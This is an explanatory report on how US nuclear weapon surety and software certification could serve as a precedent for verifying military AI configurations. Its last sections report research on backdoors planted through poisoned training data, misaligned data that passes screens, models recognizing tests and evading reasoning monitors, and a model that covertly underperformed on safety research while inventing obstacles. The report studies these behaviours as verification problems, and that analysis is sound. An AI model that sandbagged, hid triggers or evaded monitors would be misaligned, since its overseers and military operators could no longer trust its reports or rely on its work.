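# Nuclear Weapons Surety and Use-Control Codes as a Precedent for Verifying Military AI Configurations

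## What nuclear surety is and what an authorized configuration means

A commander of automated forces, such as a fleet of drones steered by an artificial intelligence (AI) model, needs to know that every machine is running the model and settings that the responsible authorities approved. The United States has worked on a related problem for more than sixty years. Its armed forces must know that each nuclear weapon is in an approved state, that nobody can use it without authority, and that it will work if the president orders its use. This field is called nuclear surety, and it covers the safety, security, reliability and control of nuclear weapons and the systems that carry them.

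The same problem already arises with military AI. Defense contractors build systems that assign tasks to drones automatically, and several have brought in leading AI companies. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. The stakes could grow well beyond a misdirected drone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out in a footnote on civilian control that if a country's military came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled them would in effect control the country.

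Some proposals address this problem. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that military personnel should be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special hardware inside a drone might verify claims about the drone's configuration, but calls the idea speculative and notes that it would be hard to stop the owner from replacing the chip once a war starts. Nuclear surety has the advantage of long practice and known failures.

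### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, states the goal in roughly these terms, and insiders call it the always/never rule. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it a dilemma. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, traces both requirements to deterrence, because leaders want to rule out accidental or unauthorized use and also want an enemy to be certain of retaliation, even after a surprise attack. Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, thought the two requirements together were impossible for the military to meet. In a passage of *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the blogger Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he judged that the Cold War commands had been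 less successful than people believed, but more successful than anyone should have expected.

The two demands conflict because a part that stops a weapon from going off must also let it go off when the order comes, and sometimes it doesn't. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives a clear case, the W47 warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. Its designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted a warhead that would produce no nuclear yield if an accident set off the high explosive at a single point. A moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 kept them from developing one, so they added a mechanical safety device. Such devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers fully expected this one to work too.

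The mechanism then corroded, and in a large number of the warheads that engineers sampled, it would not complete its arming operation. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing with age. A part that served the "never" requirement had caused these warheads to fail the "always" requirement. Livermore had to replace the whole primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest of the warhead. Miller and colleagues told the story to argue against tighter limits on nuclear testing, and readers may discount that argument, but the fault itself is not in much doubt.

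When "always" and "never" conflict in warhead design, American practice favors "never". The list of military requirements that Miller and colleagues described put nuclear safety first and operational reliability fourth, after size and weight and protection against scattering plutonium. The Department of Defense also sets numerical limits for "never". Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million.

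Later rules try to catch problems like the W47's in advance. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires anyone who adds a control for one aspect of surety to check whether it harms the others. The order also covers denial of authorized use, which means a failure or hostile act that stops a weapon from working when its use is properly authorized. The order's definition focuses on unauthorized acts and includes the mere perception that a critical component is not functioning properly, so a saboteur who convinces a crew that an intact weapon is broken has also denied its use.

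### The four surety standards

The Defense Department's basic rules fit on half a page. In plain words, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires measures to ensure that:

1. A weapon in an accident or other incident, or one that a crew has jettisoned in an emergency, produces no nuclear yield.
2. Nobody deliberately readies, arms, launches or releases a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
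3. Nobody does any of those things by mistake, and no malfunction does them either, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones such as a fire.
4. Nobody gains access to a weapon or interferes with it without authorization, by physical or digital means, in a way that could lead to its loss or unauthorized use.

The words about digital means are new. The fourth standard in the older version, reproduced in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), called only for "adequate security". In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official who announced the revision said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording has no force until the department and the services issue detailed rules to implement it.

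All four standards use the word "prevent", which the Department of Defense defines as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. The department's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) already used a similar qualification, "acceptable assurance".

All four standards are also about "never". The second makes an exception for proper orders but doesn't require the weapon to work when they arrive. This matters for anyone who wants to borrow the standards, because a fleet of drones that never switched on would satisfy all four. The "always" requirement comes from the Defense Department's definition of surety, which covers any loss of a weapon's effectiveness, and from the Energy Department's rules on denial of authorized use. The Energy Department's own definition of surety leaves out reliability, however, and no definition is universally accepted,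 according to the Defense Department's handbook.

### Four questions about one machine

"Is this machine all right?" runs together several questions that have different answers and need different evidence. It helps to give each a name.

- **Identity:** is this the approved item?
- **Integrity:** has anyone or anything altered it?
- **Authority:** has someone with the right to order its use done so?
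- **Behavior:** does the approved item behave safely, and work as intended?

Establishing an item's identity starts with nuclear certification, the formal finding that equipment, software, procedures, people and units may be used with nuclear weapons. Certification defines the approved item, and records and checks at each handover must then show that a particular object matches it. Appearance can be misleading. According to Help Net Security, the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20.

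To protect integrity, nuclear forces rely on seals, guards and the two-person concept. Under this concept, nobody may be alone with a weapon or critical part, and each person present must be able to spot a wrong act by the other. The Department of Energy also conducts surveillance of the stockpile to confirm that use-control devices still meet their requirements and that nobody has altered them.

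Codes address whether the use of a weapon is authorized. Use control, the set of measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use, includes the permissive action link (PAL), a coded device in a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Crews also check that an order is genuine with sealed authenticators, which are codes kept in a sealed holder until needed. A PAL addresses only authority, so if the corroded W47 had carried one, the right code would have unlocked a weapon that didn't work.

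Assuring a weapon's behavior requires design rules, independent analysis and testing. One design feature, the stronglink, is easily confused with a permissive action link (PAL). A stronglink is a switch that lets electrical energy reach the firing system only after it receives a particular pattern of pulses. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning or static electricity will not reproduce, so the stronglink mainly guards against accidents, whereas the PAL's code guards against unauthorized use.

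An item can pass checks of identity, integrity and authority and still fail to behave as intended. The W80, the warhead for the air-launched cruise missile, was ready for deployment when its designers ran a nuclear test at the lowest temperature it had to withstand. It had done well in earlier nuclear tests and in nonnuclear tests at that same temperature, but the primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the second stage. Nobody had tampered with the warhead, and it was built as its designers intended. Miller and colleagues concluded from cases like this that there is no such thing as a thoroughly tested weapon. AI models receive a far greater variety of inputs, so they are probably no easier to test thoroughly.

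### Weights, settings, hashes and signatures

In the case of a drone, the "item" would consist mostly of files. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights. During training, computers run the model on a large amount of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. After training, the weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. Ten billion weights at two bytes each make a file of 20 gigabytes. Nobody can tell by reading such a file what the model will do or whether someone has retrained it.

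Much of a drone's behavior also depends on its settings files. These may set how confident the model must be before it reports a target, what written instructions it starts from, or where the drone may fly. Two drones with identical weights will behave quite differently if one reports a target at 95 percent confidence and the other at 50. An authorized configuration therefore has to cover everything that determines what a fielded machine does: software, weights, settings, data files and the hardware they run on. Nuclear practice already covers nearly all of this. The Department of the Air Force counts scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files as software when they affect how a weapon system operates, and its software manual also applies to chips with built-in logic. Model weights seem to fit that definition of software easily.

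A cryptographic hash avoids the slow work of comparing a 20-gigabyte file with a master copy number by number. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file, which a program computes by running the whole file through a fixed mathematical procedure. Its length is the same for files of any size, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 standard. If a single bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the fingerprint change. Two different files can in principle share a fingerprint, but finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, and the method is sound as long as nobody has a practical shortcut. If the fingerprint of the file on the drone matches that of the approved file, the two files are the same for all practical purposes.

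An intruder who replaces the file may also replace the reference fingerprint. A digital signature solves this problem. The approving office keeps a secret number, called a private key, and gives every machine the matching public key. It computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Any machine with the public key can then confirm that the signature fits the file, and forging a signature without the private key is not feasible. The signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key approved this particular file. It does not show that the office was right to approve the file or that the approval is still current, since an old version with a known fault keeps its valid signature until someone revokes it. A signed file in storage also does not prove that the machine has loaded that file and no other.

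A signature on an AI system's files does a different job from a PAL code. The signature verifies the exact contents of a file but does not authorize its use. A PAL code permits the use of a warhead and carries no information about the warhead's state. If a force had only signatures, it would know what its drones were running but could not stop a thief from launching one. Unlock codes alone could stop the thief, but the force would not know what its drones were running.

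Identity and integrity are easier to verify for files than for warheads, because a file can be copied perfectly. Miller and colleagues reported that a weapon cannot be replicated exactly, because materials, suppliers and workers all change. When Livermore rebuilt the W68 warhead with a more stable explosive, a nuclear test gave less yield than expected, and the laboratory could not explain why. But a hash is so precise that checking it can repeat the W47's problem of denying authorized use. One flipped bit in a memory chip may not affect the model's behavior, but the hash will no longer match. If a mismatch shuts the drone down, an enemy who can flip bits or fake the alarm can ground the fleet. If the drone keeps flying despite a mismatch, the check does not prevent unauthorized use.

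### The classified part of the record

Much of the nuclear evidence is secret. The Department of Defense lists its instructions on controlling nuclear weapons use and on protecting the equipment that handles their codes as classified, and the Department of Energy does the same for the manual on handling PAL codes. Even in a report written for public release, Miller and colleagues had to call one troubled warhead "WXX". Outsiders can read the general rules, learn what most of the devices are for, and study the failures that have become public, but they mostly have to take the word of the agencies in charge on how well a PAL resists a skilled attacker and how often the codes have gone wrong.

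The secrecy is also a control. Information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections and set it off is categorized as Sigma 14, and the Defense Department bars anyone with access to this information from the two-person teams that can get near a weapon.

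## How nuclear weapon software is certified before it is fielded

The U.S. Air Force must certify software before its units can use it with live nuclear weapons. Two public rulebooks cover most of the process. Instruction 63-125, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), covers a system from the first proposal to its use in the field. The Air Force last changed it in March 2026, partly to add a tool for submitting and tracking applications. Manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's software manual, sets the technical requirements and was last changed in August 2022. The practice predates both rulebooks. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994) covered hardware, software and procedures, and it replaced regulations from 1987 and 1988.

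These rules mostly concern the aircraft, missiles and test equipment around the warhead. The Department of Energy and the National Security Agency qualify the software in the equipment they supply, and the Air Force accepts it without a design certification of its own. This exemption applies only while the software runs in the environment where the agency qualified it, with the same processor design, clock rate, operating system and compiler.

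The manual counts scripts, settings and data files as software, so changing a number in a settings file can require as much scrutiny as new code. One small exception seems to be that an update to test equipment does not by itself trigger an independent evaluation if it changes only the constants that set a test's limits.

### The impact statement and the requirements plan

The program office, which develops or maintains the system, starts the process by submitting a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement. The statement describes the new system or change and gives the program manager's view of whether it affects certification. It is due at least 45 days before the office asks contractors for proposals, or before an equivalent milestone, so that certification requirements can still shape the design.

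The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center circulates the statement to the offices that control each part of certification, such as the Air Force Safety Center. The person who wants the change also writes the first assessment of it, which is an obvious weakness. An older standard, the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, dealt with this by having reviewers cover every part of certification, including parts the program office had not listed as affected. But such a review can't catch a change if nobody submits a statement for it.

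If the reviewers find no effect, the center sends a letter to that effect and the process ends. Otherwise it drafts a basic Certification Requirements Plan, which lists the tasks, and the program office adds how and when it will do them. All the reviewing offices sign the plan, and they must sign again after every revision. According to the U.S. Air Force's certification instruction, a plan can call for up to five kinds of work:

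- showing that the equipment is compatible with the weapon
- showing that the design is safe
- writing safety rules for operating the system, which an under secretary of defense approves
- approving the technical orders, which are the manuals that crews and mechanics follow
- certifying the first unit that will use the system

Most of the work on software falls under the second.

### Tracing the critical signals

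A critical signal is an action or message that readies, launches, releases or makes safe a nuclear weapon. The Department of the Air Force recognizes seven types. "Authorize" is the entry of a PAL code or something similar. "Prearm" is an initial, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission. "Arm" readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system, "launch" fires a missile's motors, and "release" separates a weapon from an aircraft. "Navigation validation" confirms the location of the target before the fuze can work. The seventh type, the safing command, returns the weapon to a safe state.

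The program office must trace each of these signals from "human intent", meaning the deliberate act of an authorized person, to the function it activates. The trace lists each component along the way, how it could affect the signal, and what protects the signal. The trace goes into the impact statement whenever a change involves the signal's path or something connected to it, so reviewers can see which signals an update might affect.

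A component on the path needs the closest scrutiny only if it interprets the signal, or if it can alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state. The manual's example is a component that converts a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the signal is encrypted and the converter can't read it, the converter has no safety impact, even though every prearm signal passes through it. Encryption therefore reduces the amount of software that analysts must examine in depth.

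Software can also be exempt from certification because of where human intent is considered to begin. Aircraft mission planning software needs no safety design certification because a person still enters the targeting data into the weapon system, and that act counts as human intent. But if a faulty planning program produces wrong coordinates and a crew member copies them, that act still counts as human intent even though the target is wrong.

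The manual's treatment of failed signals shows that it mainly serves the "never" half of the always/never rule. The department classes a prearm signal that fails to get through as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem. It does class a failed safing command as a safety problem, and software must give safing commands priority over every other message. It is hard to fully accept the department's claim that none of its software requirements harms reliability. Software must stop all critical signals when it detects an unrecoverable fault that affects them, so a false alarm would stop a properly ordered launch.

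### Three levels of verification

The Safety Center's nuclear weapons branch decides how much checking a component needs. The most demanding level is cross-check analysis. Below it are the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (technical evaluation for short) and then regression testing, the retesting of certified software after a change.

| | Cross-check analysis | Technical evaluation | Regression testing |
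|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | The software starts, validates or can affect a critical signal, or shares memory with software that can | The software carries targeting data, supplies navigation data or tests weapon components | An update to other software might still disturb a critical signal |
| What it looks for | Errors, unintended functions and deliberate sabotage | Failures to meet the safety requirements | New faults in critical signals, safing commands and interfaces |
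| Who does it | An independent organization | An independent organization | Usually the developer |
| Whose tests | The analysts' own tests for sabotage and unintended functions | The developer's tests are allowed | The developer's tests |

Cross-check analysis differs from the other two mainly in how much the team trusts the developer. Most software evaluators assume that faults are honest mistakes, but a cross-check team has to consider that someone may have introduced one on purpose. It must show that the software performs its authorized functions and nothing else. To protect its own work against sabotage, the team keeps code, tools and test procedures in a system that records who changed what, in a form that nobody can forge or later deny.

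Small design differences can change the level of verification a component needs. A component that supplies navigation data normally needs a technical evaluation, but the Air Force can skip this if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different physical effects, such as an inertial system and a radar. The software that merges the sources would most likely need the full cross-check analysis, since an error there could corrupt the data from all of them. Even unchanged code must be verified again, at the level the component would normally need, if it is moved to a different processor or rebuilt with different tools.

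At the two upper levels, the verifiers break the plan's safety requirements down into goals specific enough to test. They trace each requirement to a test and each test back to a requirement. They must read the source code, including code that another program generated, rather than rely on documents alone. Final tests run on production hardware or a demonstrable equivalent. The department expects analysis and inspection to be generally enough to show compliance, but considers running the software more likely to reveal odd behavior in complex systems.

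When a developer modifies certified code and the Safety Center orders a cross-check, the team must analyze every component that exchanges data with the modified software, not just the changed lines.

### Keeping the verifiers independent

The two upper levels require a verifying organization that is independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work. The verifier and developer may not belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, their chains of command may not meet below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. They may use the same laboratory at different times, but a cross-check team needs a justification and government-approved oversight to do so.

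The Department of the Air Force also keeps the verifiers' methods from the developers. Verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their plans, procedures or tool configurations. Their fault reports must leave out anything that would reveal to the developer which test found the fault. A developer who knows the tests can write software that passes them without being safe, and a saboteur can hide code in places they don't cover. The secrecy presumably slows repairs, because programmers may struggle to reproduce a fault without knowing how it was found.

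People can also carry methods with them, so a program's development team may not hire a former verifier for three years or the length of the most recent release cycle, whichever is longer. The former verifier may still work for the same contractor on another program.

Verifiers send ordinary fault reports to the program office. If a fault looks like intentional sabotage, they must report it directly to the Safety Center.

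The weakest point is probably the choice of verifier. The program office picks the organization, subject to the Safety Center's approval. The rules require the verifier to be separate from the developer, but they do not require the same separation from the program office, which has a schedule to meet. The Safety Center partly offsets this by approving the verification plan before the tests run and receiving the final report directly from the verifiers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the parent instruction for nuclear safety, also lets the center order a second, independent evaluation of the program office's safety case.

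### Rebuilding the program from its source

Analysts read source code, but a processor runs machine instructions, which a compiler produces from the source. A developer could show the analysts clean source and deliver a program built from something else, such as a later version with an extra routine. To rule this out, the analysts build the program themselves. They get the compiler and other tools from the original supplier wherever they can, compile the source they reviewed, and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's program. Where necessary, they turn the machine code back into readable instructions and compare those.

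The comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same program. Partly for this reason, the manual restricts new application software to Ada, C and C++, apart from approved uses of assembly language, and rejects just-in-time compilation, which translates code while the program runs and may translate it differently each time.

Comparing the two copies would not, however, reveal hostile code inserted by a rigged compiler, because the developer and the verifiers use the same compiler and both copies would contain that code. The department does not certify compilers. It tells developers to buy them in ways that keep the seller from learning that they are for a nuclear weapon, and the Safety Center can disqualify a tool or vendor based on threat information. Hiding the purpose of the purchase makes a targeted attack much harder, but it does not protect against an attack on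 everyone who uses the compiler.

Certification of ordinary hardware does not include a comparable check. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023), which amends and reproduces the companion manual on hardware, the Safety Center evaluates designs before production and does not have to confirm that the factory followed them. Custom chips are an exception because they count as software, so verifiers must show that the production chip is logically equivalent to its source code.

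### The letter, the list and the release

Once the design is stable, the program office writes a nuclear surety evaluation, in which it goes through the safety criteria and recommends certification with or without restrictions. The U.S. Air Force's surety instruction sets the deadlines. The evaluation is due at least 60 days before the office needs the certification, or 120 days before a formal safety study if the system requires one. Any independent evaluation is due at least 20 days before the certification date.

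These deadlines cover only the last stretch, because cross-check analysis runs throughout development. The rules don't specify the total time or cost, and they provide little information about the most interesting recent case, the F-35A fighter. In March 2024, the U.S. Air Force updated *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), the supplement for its forces in Europe and Africa, to support F-35 operations, but the supplement does not describe what certifying the aircraft involved.

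If the Safety Center is satisfied, it sends a Nuclear Safety Design Certification letter to the Nuclear Weapons Center. The item then moves toward being listed in the Master Nuclear Certification List, a restricted web database that is the sole authority on the status of certified equipment, software and facilities. An item marked "Design" has passed design certification, but units may not yet use it in nuclear operations. Its status changes to "Nuclear" after the first unit has trained and screened its people and earned a "Ready" rating in an initial inspection. Each later unit needs its own initial inspection.

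The list of certified items exists partly to show whether an approval is still current, which a digital signature can't do. The U.S. Air Force updates the list on the last working day of each month, and sooner if operations require it. Commands must have their nuclear units review the changes at least monthly. Once a year, units also check the identification plate on each piece of certified support equipment against the list, with some exemptions. The Air Force can restrict a single damaged or modified item by its serial number while the rest of the type stays certified. NATO allies that host American weapons have no access to the database and work from a spreadsheet extract, which can go out of date without the user noticing.

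The command that will use the item then authorizes its release, and the program office issues it through a technical order. The office may field only the certified configuration for nuclear use, and a bit-for-bit comparison is one accepted way to prove that the proposed version matches the certified one. The machine must also check its programs as it loads them. An aircraft can legitimately carry uncertified software, because the Air Force sometimes releases an item for conventional missions or training before it is certified.

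After release, the responsible offices monitor inspection results, fault reports and system tests. If a change affects certification, the item goes back to the first step. The Safety Center can withdraw its certification if analysis, testing or experience shows that an item is not safe enough, and any Air Force agency can recommend withdrawal.

### Limits on change

The Department of the Air Force tells program offices not to submit partial releases of nuclear system software for certification, meaning versions with known defects that a later release is supposed to fix. It also won't certify one component of nuclear critical software apart from the rest. Components that are safe alone may become unsafe when they share a processor or an area of memory.

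Software may not modify its own instructions or those of any other program, because a machine's software could then differ from the certified configuration without anyone installing new software.

The department also bans continuous delivery for any software that needs cross-check analysis or a technical evaluation. Under continuous delivery, a company releases each update once it passes the developer's tests, many of which are automatic. This is safe only if those tests are sufficient, and nuclear certification is based on the assumption that they are not. The department points out that American and European aviation regulators and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also use independent verification for safety-critical software.

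The 2022 change to the manual added a way to update the remaining software more quickly. The program office must separate it from the nuclear critical software in four ways:

- **Memory:** the two run on separate processors, or in partitions, which are areas of memory that the operating system keeps other programs from touching.
- **Inputs:** the nuclear critical software accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
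- **Outputs:** status information travels only outward, over a physically one-way link. The critical software sends it automatically, because even a request for data would be an input.
- **Secrecy:** the critical software encrypts any critical signal that leaves its control, and the outside software can't decrypt it.

The independent verifiers review this design and the release process. If they and the Safety Center agree that the separation holds, the Safety Center should let the developer release regular updates to the outside software without a new safety certification each time. Regression tests must run automatically on every release. If the tests take too long, the program office is supposed to add resources and may not cut tests to meet a deadline. The Safety Center can still order a new cross-check of unchanged critical software once enough changes have built up around it.

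A program office can update most of a system quickly if it keeps the nuclear critical software small and well separated from the rest, because far fewer changes then need independent verification.

### A display change and a prearm change

Suppose a bomber's program office wants to rearrange the fuel page on a cockpit screen. The page has no weapon functions and runs in its own partition, but its data travel on the same bus as messages from the weapon-control software. The office submits an impact statement with its trace of the critical signals, and the Safety Center decides that regression testing is enough. The developer then runs all its tests of critical signals, safing commands and the interfaces between the two programs on production-equivalent hardware. If the update required rebuilding the weapon-control software, the developer must also show that the rebuilt version is identical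 to the certified one. A program office representative signs the results.

Later changes to the fuel page could be released through continuous delivery if a one-way link replaced the shared bus and the rest of the separation described above were in place. But even a new color for the fuel gauge would require cross-check analysis if the page shared unprotected memory with the prearm code.

Screens with weapon controls have their own rules. A label may appear beside a button only if the button can start that function. Pressing a button twice must not turn "lock" into "unlock". The crew must get a clear notice when a changeable display begins to control nuclear weapons.

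Now suppose the office wants to change the code that handles the prearm signal. This code creates a critical signal, so it needs cross-check analysis, and the verifiers must write their own tests for sabotage and unintended actions. They would check, among other things, that:

- the stored software does not contain the prearm pattern in directly usable form
- the software assembles the pattern only after the operator acts, and overwrites it after sending it
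- a single action by the operator cancels the signal
- the weapon cannot launch or separate without two distinct human actions, such as prearming and release

They would also check how the software represents its state. If it stored "safe" as 0 and "prearmed" as 1, one flipped bit in memory would turn "safe" into "prearmed". The manual requires patterns that two flipped bits cannot turn into another valid value, so any two valid patterns must differ in at least three places. For example, 01101001 and 10100101 differ in four places. Two flipped bits in the first would produce an invalid value, which the software could reject.

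After these checks, the verifiers rebuild the program and compare it with the delivered version. The program office submits its surety evaluation, the Safety Center issues a letter, and the new version goes onto the list before any unit uses it with a nuclear weapon. Even if the prearm change were only a few lines long, it would need far more work than a complete redesign of the fuel page.

### Deviations

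A program office that can't meet a requirement may ask for a deviation, which is formal permission to depart from it. The U.S. Air Force's surety instruction allows deviations only for operational necessity and requires a compensatory measure, meaning another step that reduces the risk. A deviation can be permanent if a fix is impractical or too expensive, but the command that owns it must review it every year.

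If the office proposes another safeguard in place of a design requirement, it must estimate the probability and severity of what could go wrong. The probabilities run from one in ten to one in a trillion over the system's lifetime. The Air Force found the usual risk scale of low, medium, serious and high too short for nuclear weapons, so it added "very high", "extreme" and "existential". The estimate must show that the total risk is no worse than "high". The Office of the Secretary of Defense decides whether to accept anything above that. This method works better for worn parts and electrical faults than for sabotage, because nobody has a good way to estimate the probability that a programmer has hidden something.

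The commander of the major command accepts the risk for deviations in operations. If the Safety Center does not endorse the decision, it may refuse or remove the item's safety design certification. Reviewers must also consider deviations together, since two that are harmless separately may combine to create a vulnerability. Every March, the Safety Center sends the Air Force's chief of staff an assessment of the combined effect of all deviations.

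Older systems may fall short of current criteria without a deviation, because the Air Force does not require an operational system to meet criteria adopted after the system entered service. Current criteria apply when someone modifies the system, although the Department of the Air Force lets developers modify old software under the development standard they first used, such as one from 1988, if the current standards are not feasible. "Certified" therefore means that a system met the rules in force at its last certification. The policy also gives a program office some reason not to modify an old system, because a modification can add requirements that the original design did not have to meet.

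## Certifying an AI model to the same standard

Several of the Air Force's certification rules would work for an AI model with little change. An organization with no ties to the developer can test the model and keep its tests secret. Secrecy matters more here than for ordinary software, because a developer who had the test questions could train the model on them. Freezing a release is also easy, since a hash identifies one exact set of weights.

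The ban on software that modifies itself also carries over to AI models. Many AI agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a model that reads its old notes may behave differently from the model the verifiers tested, even if its weights haven't changed. A certified drone would therefore have to start every mission with approved notes or none, which program offices may not like.

Analysts can trace critical signals from an operator's command to the model, and from the model's output to the weapon, but they cannot trace them through the model itself. An image passes through billions of multiplications and additions there, and most of them contribute a little to every output.

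Cross-check analysis centers on reading source code, and this is the rule that fails outright for an AI model. Analysts can read the short program that runs the network, but the behavior is in the weights. If a line of C armed a weapon whenever a counter reached 900, a careful reader would find it. Training could spread the same behavior over millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Nobody knows how to rule out such hidden functions in a large neural network.

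### Checking the training data instead

A model's training data is the closest thing it has to source code. In principle, verifiers could retrain the model on the same data and compare the two sets of weights bit for bit. But the computers that train large models add numbers in a different order each run, which changes the rounding errors, so two runs rarely produce identical weights. The government also usually lacks the data. In CFR's *What Trump's national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the United States as a large customer of a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate.

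Screening training data is unreliable even when verifiers have access to it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen of this kind but still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude could practice against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The practice helped Claude a great deal, and the Air Force's rule that verifiers hide their methods would make such practice harder.

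Bad data can also pass a tougher check, in which someone trains a model on the data and examines the result. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model with about eight billion weights to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the lists with 100,000 clean ones that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture replied in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. It had learned a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

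A plausible explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in the data ties the German to the name specifically. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the cue for German. The effect was smaller in a harmful version of the experiment, where Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7 percent of the time, about the same as the untrained model. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the mixture, the rate rose to 15.7 percent.

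These were small models, and speaking German is very different from ignoring enemy tanks. But a verifier who examined only the poisoned file would have passed it. For a similar reason, the Air Force refuses to certify one component of nuclear critical software separately from the rest. For a model, that rule would have to cover all the training data in its final proportions, including data with nothing visibly wrong in it, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies in which harmless or unrelated training data made models misaligned.

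### What audits of a finished model can find

Auditors do better when they have access to a model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would rate highly. Four teams that did not know the aim then searched for it. Three had the weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. A military buyer that cannot get the weights and training data from a supplier has the same limited access as the fourth team.

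Some signs of trouble are visible in a model's internal activity. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers found internal patterns, called "misaligned persona" features, that predict this effect and help cause it. Verifiers could add a check for these patterns to a certification test, but it would catch only the kinds of problems that people have already studied, while a cross-check team is supposed to find new kinds too.

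Most of the evidence therefore has to come from testing behavior. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below a limit *L*, testers need enough trials that a model with failure probability *L* would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time. That takes about 3/*L* trials without a failure, or about three million for a limit of one in a million, the nuclear figure for accidents. Nuclear engineers supplement trials with arguments from the design of independent parts, but most such arguments can't be made for an AI model because its weights are unreadable.

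The trials must also resemble real use, and a backdoor undermines this condition because the attacker chooses an input that testers are unlikely to try. Testers who ran a million prompts without the name Michael would not have discovered the German.

Models can also recognize tests. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing group Apollo trained two models to reason about a set of rules against covert action before they acted. Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the models often recognized that they were in a test, which makes the drop hard to interpret. Keeping the tests secret from the developer doesn't help if the model can tell a test from a mission. Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that recognized emissions tests, but somebody had written that code, and researchers eventually found it.

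The developers are fairly frank about these limits. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and notes that the researchers did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which a monitor can read. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade such monitors when testers told them to.

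### An approved model can still misbehave

GPT-6 Astra also provides the clearest case of a released model that underperforms without disclosing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but the company did not find the exact cause. It thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks.

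Nobody had tampered with Astra, so a hash check would have found nothing wrong. For a military user, the same behavior would be very close to denial of authorized use. If a drone's model underperformed this way on certain missions, it might report no targets, and this would look to its operators like an ordinary empty search.

Other failures appear only after a model has been at work for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

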